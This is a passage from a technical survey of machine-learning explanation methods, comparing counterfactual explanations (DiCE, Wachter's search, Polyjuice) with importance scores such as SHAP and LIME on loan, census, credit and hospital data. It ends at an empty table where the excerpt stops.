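The explanation that Loans 1 and 4 share changes the loan amount to its average but leaves the monthly instalment as it was. All the loans have the same interest rate and term, so the instalment follows almost exactly from the amount. Loan 1 was for $28,000, with an instalment of about $940. Changing only the amount gives an application that could not exist, because the borrower would repay more than $33,000 on a loan of just under $12,000. The data also record the upper and lower ends of a credit-score range as separate features, and some of the sets for Loan 1 change only one end.

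Because the loan amount and the instalment carry nearly the same information, a logistic regression can divide the weight between them in many ways with little effect on its predictions for real loans. A model that put most of the weight on the instalment could have refused the same applicants, but changing the loan amount alone might not have reversed either refusal. The SHAP scores of the two features would also have changed.

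Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacement values that depend on the applicant. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression to the applicants the system would approve, predicting that feature from the other eleven. They replaced the applicant's value with the one predicted from the applicant's other features.

| | Loan 1 | Loan 2 | Loan 3 | Loan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount minus average | $16,122 | $15,722 | $6,672 | $12,372 |
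| Loan amount minus expected value | $123 | $79 | −$13 | $1 |
| Income minus average | −$9,065 | −$9,065 | −$27,065 | −$15,065 |
| Income minus expected value | −$32,568 | −$85,302 | −$29,903 | −$32,926 |
| Explanations with expected values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations. For Loans 1, 2 and 4, the only remaining explanation was that income was too low. Loan 3 had that explanation and two others, each combining a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history with one other feature.

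Fernández-Loría and colleagues take the tiny gaps in the loan amount to mean that similar approved applicants ask for similar sums. A simpler explanation is that the instalment is one of the predictors, so the regression can predict the amount from it. The same happens with the two ends of the credit-score range, which have gaps of 0 for all four loans. So the loan amount may have dropped out because another column duplicates it, even if the amount was unusually large for applicants like these.

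The income gap for Loan 2 is also suspect. This applicant had 29 more open credit lines than average, and the regression may predict a very high income for anyone with so many. An extra $85,302 a year would reverse the refusal, but a much smaller rise might too, because the definition requires testing only the full replacement.

Even so, they have good reason to let the choice depend on who is asking. An investor deciding whether to fund a loan may want a comparison with the average borrower. A 20-year-old student, whose credit history is short compared with the average borrower's but not for a student, would learn more from a comparison with other students.

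SHAP involves the same choice, and Chen and colleagues compare two versions. The interventional version, which their formula describes, ignores the known features when it fills in the missing ones, so it can query the model on impossible rows. The observational version fills in values that fit the known features, but it can assign importance to features the model doesn't use. In a linear model of mortality that didn't include body mass index, it assigned importance to body mass index because that feature was correlated with ones the model did use.

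Chen and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data and changed up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the order came from interventional rather than observational Shapley values. This is almost inevitable under their formula, because a feature's interventional score in a linear model equals the fall produced by setting that feature to the average. In a second test, which aimed to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated response to a drug, the observational ranking recovered more of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the question is about the model or about the world that produced the data, and a refused applicant's question is about the model.

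### Impossibility theorems for importance scores

Better replacement values don't remove a more general limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many importance methods cannot reliably show how a flexible model behaves near the instance. The proof covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background rows.
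- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

The interventional version of SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a background row to the instance. LIME and plain gradients lack them, so the theorem doesn't apply to either.

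A model with one feature is enough to see why completeness causes trouble. Let the applicant's income be $30,000, and let there be two background rows, with incomes of $30,000 and $60,000. The SHAP score is the output at $30,000 minus the average of the two outputs, which simplifies to

$$\phi=\frac{f(30{,}000)-f(60{,}000)}{2}$$

If the output is 0.5 at both incomes, the score is 0, whether the output rises, falls or stays flat between $28,000 and $32,000. Changing the model's output at $60,000 can also give it any score without changing its behaviour in that range.

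Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the instance and any score, some model has both. The proof requires that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the instance, with some background values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to join the local behaviour to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their behaviour can be inferred from their scores.

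Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of reaching the right answer under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

for every possible way of reading the scores. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

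The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores may be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had indicated which way the model's output would change, or whether it would change much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

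The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage because it treated a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, the sign of the SHAP score $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ also depends on whether the applicant's value is above or below average, so this reading would be near chance. A careful reader could correct for that. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the background row held the minimum of every feature, which fits this explanation because no value can be below its minimum. The objection does not apply to the theorem, which allows for any correction the reader might make.

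Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, because the question is about its outputs near the instance and a query returns exactly those. To find out whether a feature matters, a person can try $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the current one. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

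$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance. Ten features that can all vary at once take about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$, which people who can only query a model usually don't. A counterfactual search is direct querying too, but it looks for a flip instead of covering the neighbourhood evenly.

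### How much a counterfactual reveals about other rows

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to both kinds of explanation. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other, randomly drawn rows that the original prediction did not rule out. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth but passes it if the depth has a known limit.

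Ordinary counterfactuals also fail for deep trees and for continuous functions in general. A flexible model can put one row in another class and still give any output on the rows around it. More explanations don't help, because any finite number of them leaves the model's outputs on other rows unconstrained. The same reasoning should apply to the sets of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, since each set fixes the decision on only a few rows.

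A counterfactual that is provably the nearest one does pass, because every row closer to the instance must keep the original class. In the earlier two-feature model, the nearest flip is 0.108 away from (1, 1), so the output is 1 everywhere within that distance. Most search methods don't prove that their counterfactual is the nearest. Günther and colleagues suggest giving people extra facts about the model instead. If people know the model's score at the counterfactual and how fast the output can change, they can infer that every row in a region around the counterfactual has the same class.

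Their strict standard counts only what follows with certainty. The logistic regression in the loan study is also far simpler than the models for which these explanations fail. Some people need to know about only one row. An applicant who learns that the lender would approve a smaller loan, with every other detail unchanged, can apply for that loan whatever the model predicts for other rows.

### Too many counterfactuals

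Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't regard importance scores as faulty, but they write that these methods "were not designed to explain system decisions". If a lender uses the predicted risk to set an interest rate, there may be no cut-off to cross, and the borrower needs a breakdown of the risk.

Counterfactuals have the opposite drawback, because one decision can have many of them. Loan 4 had 15 irreducible sets. With twelve features, a decision can have up to 924, since no irreducible set can contain another. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

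In a study with Facebook data, a system sent an advertisement to people it judged likely to be over 50, using a cut-off of 41.1%. One 34-year-old user had a predicted probability of 42%. Fernández-Loría and colleagues list five pages, including those of Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley, and removing any one of them from the user's likes would have reversed the decision. Because the margin was so small, none of the five stands out as the reason. SHAP didn't give a stable answer either. In five runs with 4,100 samples each, only Paul McCartney was in the top three every time, and the top three became stable only with eight times as many samples.

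Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose ranking the sets by relevance. The user assigns a cost to changing each feature, and the search favours changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. Giving sex an infinite cost, for example, keeps it out of the explanation of a heart-attack warning. Whoever sets the costs therefore also decides which reasons are hidden. In the Facebook study, the researchers gave obscure pages a higher cost so that explanations would mention pages people recognise. One user's first explanation had included a page with 1,181 likes, while the new one consisted of "Reading", "American Idol" and "Classical", which had between 8,632 and 47,288 likes.

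The alternative is to summarise counterfactuals with importance scores. Albini and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to keep a set of counterfactuals from overwhelming the user. They use the set as the background rows for SHAP, so that the scores compare a refused applicant with similar applicants whom the model accepts. They also report whether the applicant's value for each feature is above or below that group's average, which shows the direction of change that a Shapley value does not give.

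*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) instead divides the credit within a single counterfactual. In its example, a credit-card applicant is 20 years old and earns $1,200, and the model's score of 0.2 is below the cut-off of 0.5. If the applicant were 28 and earned $4,000, the score would be 0.95. Shapley values attribute 53.3% of this increase to salary and 46.7% to age. Under the paper's definition of a counterfactual, neither change alone is enough to reach the cut-off, but an applicant who saw only the percentages could not tell.

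## Income and credit data: whether changing the top-ranked features flips the prediction

In examples from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, changing a feature with a high importance score sometimes didn't change the decision. Mothilal and colleagues measured how often this happens on ordinary tabular data. They took the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for a row, let a counterfactual search change only one of them, and recorded whether the search could flip the prediction. They then held that feature fixed and let the search change everything else.

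### Necessity and sufficiency

The measurements are based on computer scientist Joseph Halpern's account of causes. A feature's value is an actual cause of a prediction if, for some setting of the other features, the model gives the original prediction with that value and a different prediction with another value. This setting can differ from the instance. A but-for cause is stricter, because changing the feature must flip the prediction while all the other features keep the values they have in the instance.

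Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that has three yes/no features and outputs 1 when $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.6. Changing $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output, so $x_1$ is a but-for cause. Changing $x_2$ to 0 lowers the sum only to 0.5, so the output stays at 1. But $x_2$ is an actual cause, because if $x_3$ were 0, changing $x_2$ to 0 would lower the sum from 0.5 to 0.4 and flip the output.

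A value is sufficient if holding it fixed guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. None of the three features passes, since even $x_1=1$ gives an output of 0 when the other two are 0. Strict necessity and sufficiency are just as rare in trained models, so Mothilal and colleagues replace them with probabilities:

$$\alpha=\Pr(\text{changing } x_j \text{ alone flips } y \mid x_j=a,\ y=y^*),\qquad \beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a)$$

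Here $a$ is the feature's value in the instance, $y^*$ is the original prediction, and the arrow means setting the feature to $a$ whatever it was before. Necessity is $\alpha$ and sufficiency is $\beta$. The model above has only eight possible inputs, so both are easy to work out.

| Value | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 3 of 3 inputs | 3 of 4 settings |
| $x_2=1$ | 1 of 2 inputs | 2 of 4 settings |

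Real tables have too many possible rows for this, so Mothilal and colleagues estimate both quantities with a counterfactual search. If they request $n$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ rows, the estimates are

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{found when only } x_j \text{ may change}}{nN}$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{\text{found when all may change}-\text{found when } x_j \text{ is fixed}}{nN}$$

and only distinct, valid counterfactuals count as found.

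The second estimate is much stricter than $\beta$. In the small model, three of the four settings with $x_1$ held at 1 preserve the output. But a search succeeds if it finds the fourth, (1, 0, 0), so the estimated sufficiency of $x_1$ is zero when one counterfactual is requested. A low estimate therefore means that some change to the other features flips the prediction, even if most changes don't.

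### DiCE: searching for several counterfactuals at once

Mothilal and colleagues ran these searches with Wachter's method, restarted from random points, and with DiCE. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed DiCE to give people a choice, since a single counterfactual may ask for something they can't do. It searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ together:

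$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{loss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first two terms push the counterfactuals toward the desired class $y$ and keep them close to the instance $x$, as in Wachter's search. The last term rewards diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1-1/(1+d)^2$. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so most of the reward comes from the first unit of distance.

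The loss falls to zero once the model's probability for the desired class reaches about 73%. A squared loss would keep pushing the probability towards 100% and cause larger changes than necessary. For numerical columns, $d$ scales changes by the median absolute deviation, as Wachter's distance does, and averages them. A categorical column counts as 1 if it changes and 0 otherwise. By default, $\lambda_1$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ is 1. The search follows the model's gradients for up to 5,000 steps, and a final step undoes small numerical changes as long as the prediction stays flipped.

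One example is a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicted that she earns at most $50,000 a year. DiCE returned four counterfactuals.

| Education | Work | Age | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | unchanged | 65 | married, male |
| Doctorate | self-employed | 34 | none |
| unchanged | white-collar, 33 hours a week | 47 | married |
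| Professional school | 57 hours a week | unchanged | married |

The four counterfactuals are varied, but the list doesn't show whether each change was needed. The first might still flip the prediction without the change of sex, for example, and the final step would not reveal this because it restores only numerical columns. In tests on four datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals were also farther from the instance than those found by the same search without the diversity term.

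### Changing one top-ranked feature

Mothilal and colleagues used 200 test rows from each of three datasets. Adult-Income, from the 1994 US census, and LendingClub, which describes loans, have eight features each. German-Credit, which describes people who borrowed from a bank, has 20. For each row, they searched for counterfactuals in which only the feature that LIME or SHAP ranked first could change, then only the second, then only the third. For comparison, they also ran the search with every feature outside the top three free to change. They requested between one and eight counterfactuals each time.

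In German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and necessity was often below 30%, while the features outside the top three achieved almost 100%. Adult-Income showed the same pattern less strongly. Even changing all top three features together did not produce every counterfactual requested, especially in German-Credit.

This comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against five in the smaller datasets and against 17 in German-Credit. Seventeen features that each matter a little can easily flip a prediction together, even if the ranking correctly places each of them below the top three. A fairer comparison would use one low-ranked feature, or three features chosen at random. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is within the top three, where higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. The only exception was LIME's second-ranked feature in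 Adult-Income, usually education. The random deletions that Ramon and colleagues tried needed far more features than LIME-C did, which also suggests that the rankings are informative.

The number of values a feature can take also limits its necessity score, regardless of the model. Changing a two-valued feature alone can produce only one distinct counterfactual, so in a search for eight, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 12.5%, even if changing it always flips the prediction. Scores from searches for a single counterfactual do not have this limit.

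The ceiling on how many counterfactuals one feature can produce matters for LendingClub, the only dataset where a single feature dominated. LendingClub gives every loan one of seven grades, based on the borrower's credit score and other factors. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the rows and SHAP for 73%. When the search requested one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature alone was almost always enough. The feature's necessity fell as the search requested more counterfactuals, and beyond four it was lower than that of the features outside the top three. But a loan has only six other grades to move to, and some of those lie on the same side of the decision boundary, so part of the fall would have occurred however much the model relied on the grade.

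Sufficiency was close to zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit, where DiCE still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals when any one of the top three features was held fixed. In LendingClub, holding the top feature fixed prevented DiCE from finding some of them, but the feature's sufficiency was below 20%. Low scores were almost inevitable because, with seven or 19 other features free to take any value, a feature could score highly only if it nearly determined the prediction by itself.

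Wachter's method gave higher sufficiency scores on the LendingClub data when Mothilal and colleagues asked for more than one counterfactual. They attribute this to the search, which often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals without changing the top feature. A sufficiency score can therefore be high because the search was weak, even if the feature isn't sufficient.

### Importance scores from counting changes

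As in the two-feature model, Mothilal and colleagues ranked features by the share of counterfactuals that changed them. They averaged these shares over different numbers of counterfactuals. In the example of the 22-year-old woman, education, age and marital status each change in three of the four counterfactuals, so this set alone would give each of them 0.75. Weekly hours would get 0.5, while occupation, type of employer and sex would get 0.25 each, and race would get 0.

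On LendingClub, these scores correlated well with those of LIME and SHAP because all the methods put the loan grade near the top. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals, and it could turn negative as that number grew. DiCE's two most important features were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant had to support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average.

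Mothilal and colleagues suggest that the number of features is responsible. With 20 to choose from, a search can flip most predictions without changing the top-ranked ones. The diversity term adds to this, because once one counterfactual has changed an important feature, the term favors a next one that differs from it. Mothilal and colleagues varied the term's weight between 0.25 and 1 and found that the resulting scores correlated above 0.96, but they did not include a weight of zero in this check. Wachter's method has no diversity term, and its scores correlated moderately with those of LIME and SHAP on German-Credit. Wachter's scores agreed less with DiCE's than with LIME's or SHAP's, so the low figure reflects DiCE more than counterfactuals in general.

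The search itself also seems to have shaped the result. The same two features ranked first and second for 98% of the applicants, although the reasons for a prediction should vary between applicants. The distance measure may be the cause. Most people in the German records have one existing credit and one dependant, so the median absolute deviation of both columns is zero. The formula divides by this deviation, so the zero has to be replaced, and the replacement value determines how much a change in either column adds to the distance.

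SHAP was also at a disadvantage. It was slow with many background rows, so Mothilal and colleagues used a single row containing the median of every feature, which they acknowledge may have weakened it. If an applicant's value equals the median, adding that feature never changes the row, so its SHAP score is exactly zero. A counterfactual search can still change that feature and flip the prediction. Some of the disagreement was therefore certain before the experiment began, particularly for applicants with typical values.

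### Predicting hospital admissions from 222 features

The same handicap had a larger effect in a case study with many more features. A neural network predicted whether a patient arriving at an emergency department would be admitted. It used 13 triage measurements, nine demographic details such as race and insurance status, and 200 yes/no features for the patient's complaints. Mothilal and colleagues explained its predictions for 200 patients.

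The scores from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation. SHAP scored most complaints near zero, while LIME's scores varied widely. The median row probably explains much of this. Few patients have any particular complaint, so the median for each complaint is "no". SHAP must therefore give a score of zero to every complaint that a patient doesn't have, but LIME doesn't have to.

In the published version of their paper, Mothilal and colleagues report that three methods ranked the same network's features differently. DiCE ranked the triage measurements highest, LIME the complaints and SHAP the demographic details. They point out that LIME gave the demographic details little weight, so someone who saw only its ranking might think the network fair, yet DiCE often changed those details to flip a prediction. That is a good reason to investigate, but a counterfactual may change race along with several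 other features even when the prediction would flip without the change in race. Changing race alone and querying the network again would show whether race affects the prediction for a given patient.

Oddly, changing only LIME's third-ranked feature in the necessity test produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, an urgency level that the triage nurse assigns. DiCE placed the index in its top ten for more than 60% of patients, so LIME may well have underrated it. But the index has several levels, whereas a complaint is either present or absent and can supply only one counterfactual. That limit would favour the index in the necessity test even if LIME had ranked the features correctly.

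With this many features, the search also often failed to find eight distinct counterfactuals for a patient. Only 68% of those requested were valid, and only 53 of the 200 patients had a full set. Holding any of the top three features fixed did not change the 68% rate.

### Counterfactual SHAP: importance relative to nearby accepted cases

Counterfactual SHAP, the method of Albini and colleagues, avoids the median row by using counterfactuals as the background. The output when only the features in a set $S$ are known becomes

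$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D(x)}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ holds the instance's values and the rest come from a row $x'$ drawn from a set of counterfactuals $D(x)$. Ordinary SHAP uses the same background for every instance, while $D(x)$ is different for each. In the earlier two-feature model, the counterfactuals (0.88, 1) and (1, 0.49) as background would give each feature a score of 0.5, whereas the median row gave everything to $x_1$.

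In the experiments, $D(x)$ consists of the 100 nearest training rows that the model puts in the other class. These are counterfactuals only in a loose sense, because they are real rows rather than altered copies of the instance. Real rows are plausible, and using them means the test doesn't depend on how well a search method works.

Albini and colleagues tested whether the new feature-importance scores would help someone reverse a refusal. They simulated a person who changes only the highest-scoring features, in a suggested direction and by random relative amounts, until the prediction flips. They then measured how far the person had to move through the distribution of each feature. They compared the new scores with SHAP scores computed using three common backgrounds: all training rows, those with the other label, and those with the other prediction. The tests used up to 4,000 rejected rows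 from each of three datasets: home-credit, LendingClub and wine-quality.

Counterfactual SHAP led to the easier route more often than to the harder one on every dataset and against every background it was compared with. Its advantage tended to grow with the number of features the person could change. The measure counts only wins and losses, so it doesn't show how much easier the routes were. Some of the wins may also be due to better directions rather than better rankings, because Counterfactual SHAP took its suggested directions from the nearby rows, while the other versions used one overall direction per feature for everyone.

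The later paper *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this combination a theoretical basis. It proves that the two kinds of explanation become equivalent under certain conditions, once both have been modified. Suppose, for example, that the background is one counterfactual with three changes, all needed for the flip. Restoring any one of the three brings back the original class, so whichever is restored first gets all the credit. Shapley values average this credit over all orders, so each of the three gets a third and the unchanged features get nothing. Counting changes would also treat the three equally, but it would give full credit to an unnecessary change, whose Shapley value would be lower.

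### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies have compared rankings from DiCE's counterfactuals with those from LIME and SHAP, and most found more agreement than there was on German-Credit. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) measured the share of top-four features that two methods have in common.

| Methods | Diabetes data | Heart disease data |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE and SHAP | 67% | 53% |
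| DiCE and LIME | 71% | 71% |
| SHAP and LIME | 84% | 69% |

The diabetes data have eight features, so two random lists of four would share 50% on average. DiCE and SHAP agreed not much more than that. On the heart data, LIME agreed with DiCE about as well as it did with SHAP, so the disagreement is not simply between importance methods and counterfactual methods.

Conti and colleagues also propose a feature score that uses both the failed and the successful attempts in a counterfactual search. For each instance, they collect 50 altered rows that flip the prediction and 50 that don't, and call both groups counterfactuals. A feature scores highly if its values are distributed differently in the two groups. On the diabetes data, the top four features by this score overlapped with the other methods' top four by 46% to 57%, about what chance would give.

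The paper interprets the low overlap as complementary information, but an uninformative ranking would also produce low overlap. Its stronger evidence comes from replacing features with their averages, in ranked order, and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. The new score did best on the diabetes data and about as well as LIME on the heart data. However, the heart results include average falls of 1.8, while the paper's formula averages differences between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The size of the advantage is therefore hard to interpret.

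In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) counted how often each feature changed in DiCE's counterfactuals for 200 rejected loans and 200 severe traffic accidents, with ten counterfactuals per case. For the loans, the counts and SHAP gave the same top three features. The credit score changed in 76% of the counterfactuals, while the length of the loan, the next most frequently changed feature, changed in only 20%. The rank correlation between the full count and SHAP rankings works out at about 0.75 for the loans and 0.77 for the accidents.

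These are averages over many rows, so they can hide disagreement about individual rows. When Keshtmand and colleagues looked at small groups of similar accidents, the scores for two groups correlated with the overall scores at only 0.35 and 0.50. They also let the user ignore changes smaller than a chosen share of a feature's range. The credit score changed often, but sometimes only slightly, so its lead over other features shrinks as this threshold rises.

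The models may partly explain the better agreement. Keshtmand and colleagues used random forests, which have no gradients for DiCE's original search to follow, and Conti and colleagues used DiCE's random sampling. Neither study therefore repeats the German-Credit experiment, where the search explicitly rewarded diversity.

German-Credit also seems to be a difficult dataset for importance methods. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that the top ten features from LIME and SHAP had only six in common. With 20 features, two random lists of ten would share five on average. Random variation in LIME's sampling is probably too small to explain this disagreement. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), rankings from repeated runs of LIME on the same data had a correlation of 0.944.

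Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) measured necessity and sufficiency without a counterfactual search in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, arguing that DiCE becomes slow and unreliable when a table has many columns. Their data had 35 features describing sites where companies had drilled for oil or gas. To measure necessity, they gave one feature many different values and calculated the share that flipped the prediction. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from one row into rows of the other class and calculated the share that switched to the first row's class. Because sufficiency is a share of rows, a single exception can't reduce it to zero.

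In some tests, features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher were not more necessary or more sufficient for the prediction than lower-ranked ones. The two methods also chose different top features. For a random forest with all 35 features, SHAP ranked one estimate of a site's chance of success first for 55 of the 101 test sites, and LIME ranked it first for 25.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) applied similar measurements to language models' rankings of the features behind their own decisions. Eight models each chose one of 13 financial advisers for 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, and named three features as most influential. In 57.6% of the responses, at least one unnamed feature had a higher necessity than the weakest of the three. This comparison is also uneven, because it sets the highest of 15 necessity scores against the lowest of three. The order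 of the three named features avoids that imbalance, but its average correlation with either necessity or sufficiency was only about 0.35. Rankings of the named features by necessity and by sufficiency also correlated only weakly with each other, at between 0.18 and 0.35 across the models.

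## Polyjuice: showing the examples that importance scores fail to predict

Importance scores and altered inputs often point to different features, and a person who sees only the scores may not know where they mislead. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) uses this disagreement to choose which altered inputs to show for text classifiers. It displays SHAP scores next to a few altered sentences on which the model's output changed much more, or much less, than the scores predict.

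They use "counterfactual" loosely, for every altered sentence, even when the prediction stays the same.

### A generator that doesn't consult the model

Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2, a language model that continues a text one token at a time. Wu and colleagues trained it further on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, including paraphrases and sentences that people rewrote to change their meaning. Each training text contains the original sentence, a code for the type of change, the new sentence with blanks, and the words that fill the blanks. A user can supply only the original sentence and let Polyjuice write the rest, or also choose the code and where the blanks go. There are eight codes, illustrated here with the sentence "A dog is embraced by the woman".

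| Code | Type of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| negation | add or remove a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman |
| quantifier | change a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman |
| shuffle | swap or move phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog |
| lexical | replace one word or noun phrase | A dog is attacked by the woman |
| resemantic | replace a short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket |
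| insert | add a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman |
| delete | remove a short phrase | A dog is embraced |
| restructure | change the grammar | A dog is hugging the woman |

The codes give only partial control. Asking for a negation produced one in 47% of cases, compared with 5% for a version trained without codes. Some requests are impossible to meet, for example when the only blank is where a negation doesn't fit.

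A filter then removes nonsense. The original GPT-2 scores both sentences, and the filter drops the new one if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower. If the logarithm is natural, a new sentence can be about 22,000 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass. Wu and colleagues kept the filter loose because a stricter one might also remove fluent but surprising changes. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, were probably written by a native speaker, so some are likely to sound odd.

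Unlike MiCE, Polyjuice generates its sentences without querying the classifier, so the same pool could be used to explain any model that does the same task. In their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) question how faithful such explanations are to the model. Each displayed sentence comes with the model's actual output, so it accurately shows how the model handles that sentence, but the selection step can't show a behaviour that no sentence in the pool triggers. Wu and colleagues also found that Polyjuice slightly favours negative words over positive ones in some contexts.

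### Selecting the surprises

The paper's main example uses a model that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. Given "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", the model predicted "duplicate" with 98.2% confidence. The table shows three changes to the second question.

| Original words | Replacement | SHAP score of the original words | New prediction |
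|---|---|---|---|
| friend | woman | low | not duplicate |
| in depression | suicidal | high | duplicate |
| help | find | low | duplicate |

Only the first change gives a counterfactual example. Someone relying on the scores would expect replacing "friend" to matter little and replacing "in depression" to matter a lot, and would be wrong about both.

A surprising prediction is not necessarily a mistake. A question about a woman is arguably different from a question about a friend, so "not duplicate" is defensible. The prediction for "find" does look wrong, although it agrees with the low score for "help".

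To find surprises automatically, Wu and colleagues treat the SHAP score $s(t)$ of a word $t$ as the expected change in the model's probability when that word changes. They compare it with the changes they observe in $G_t$, the set of samples that alter the word:

$$D(t)=\frac{1}{|G_t|+1}\left(s(t)+\sum_{\hat x\in G_t}\frac{|f(x)-f(\hat x)|}{e(\hat x)}\right),\qquad \Delta(t)=D(t)-s(t)$$

Here $f$ is the model's probability for its prediction, and $e(\hat x)$ is the number of words the sample changes. Dividing by $e(\hat x)$ shares the effect equally among those words. Including $s(t)$ in the average makes a single odd sample count for less.

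The score for "depression" is 0.276. Suppose one sample replaces only that word and changes the probability by 0.10, while another replaces "in depression" with "suicidal" and changes it by 0.04. The second change counts as 0.02 because it involves two words, so $D$ is (0.276 + 0.10 + 0.02)/3 = 0.132, which is 0.144 less than expected. If "friend" has a score of 0.02 and two samples change the probability by 0.90 and 0.10, $D$ is 0.34, which is 0.32 more than expected.

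The method picks the word with the largest positive gap and the word with the largest negative gap, then shows an extreme sample for each. For the positive gap, it shows the sample with the largest change in probability after subtracting the scores of all the words altered. For the negative gap, it shows a sample that alters highly scored words but barely changes the probability.

The rule uses probabilities, so a fall from 98% to 55% counts as a large change even though the prediction stays the same. The rule as printed is also flawed, because it compares the absolute size of a change with a score that can be negative. If a word has a score of −0.2 and its only sample moves the probability by 0.2, the change matches the score in size, but the rule gives a gap of 0.2. Taking the absolute value of the score first would fix this.

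### Why masking misses natural replacements

SHAP and LIME usually estimate a word's importance by hiding it. With "friend" hidden, the second question is still about how to help someone in depression, which fits the first question well. Replacing "friend" with "woman" adds a detail that the first question lacks. Hiding "in depression" removes the subject that the two questions share, while replacing it with "suicidal" keeps the subject close. The scores may be correct for missing words and still poorly predict the effect of replacing a word.

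Hiding words also produces text unlike anything in the training data. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) used LIME to make 500 masked versions of one clinical text. The model predicted a long hospital stay with more than 75% confidence for 86 of them, including some that contained only ten tokens and made almost no sense.

One remedy is to compute the scores from natural replacements. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) hides one word at a time and uses a language model to propose words that fit the context. This gives more realistic sentences, but averaging over the proposals can still obscure a changed prediction. If one likely replacement in ten flips the prediction and the others have no effect, the average change is small.

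Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, keep LIME's regression but have a large language model fill the gaps. The language model must leave the other words unchanged. Half of the 20 samples are meant to preserve the prediction and the other half to change it. They tested whether the resulting scores rank the words that people had marked as important above the others. On this test, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

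| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
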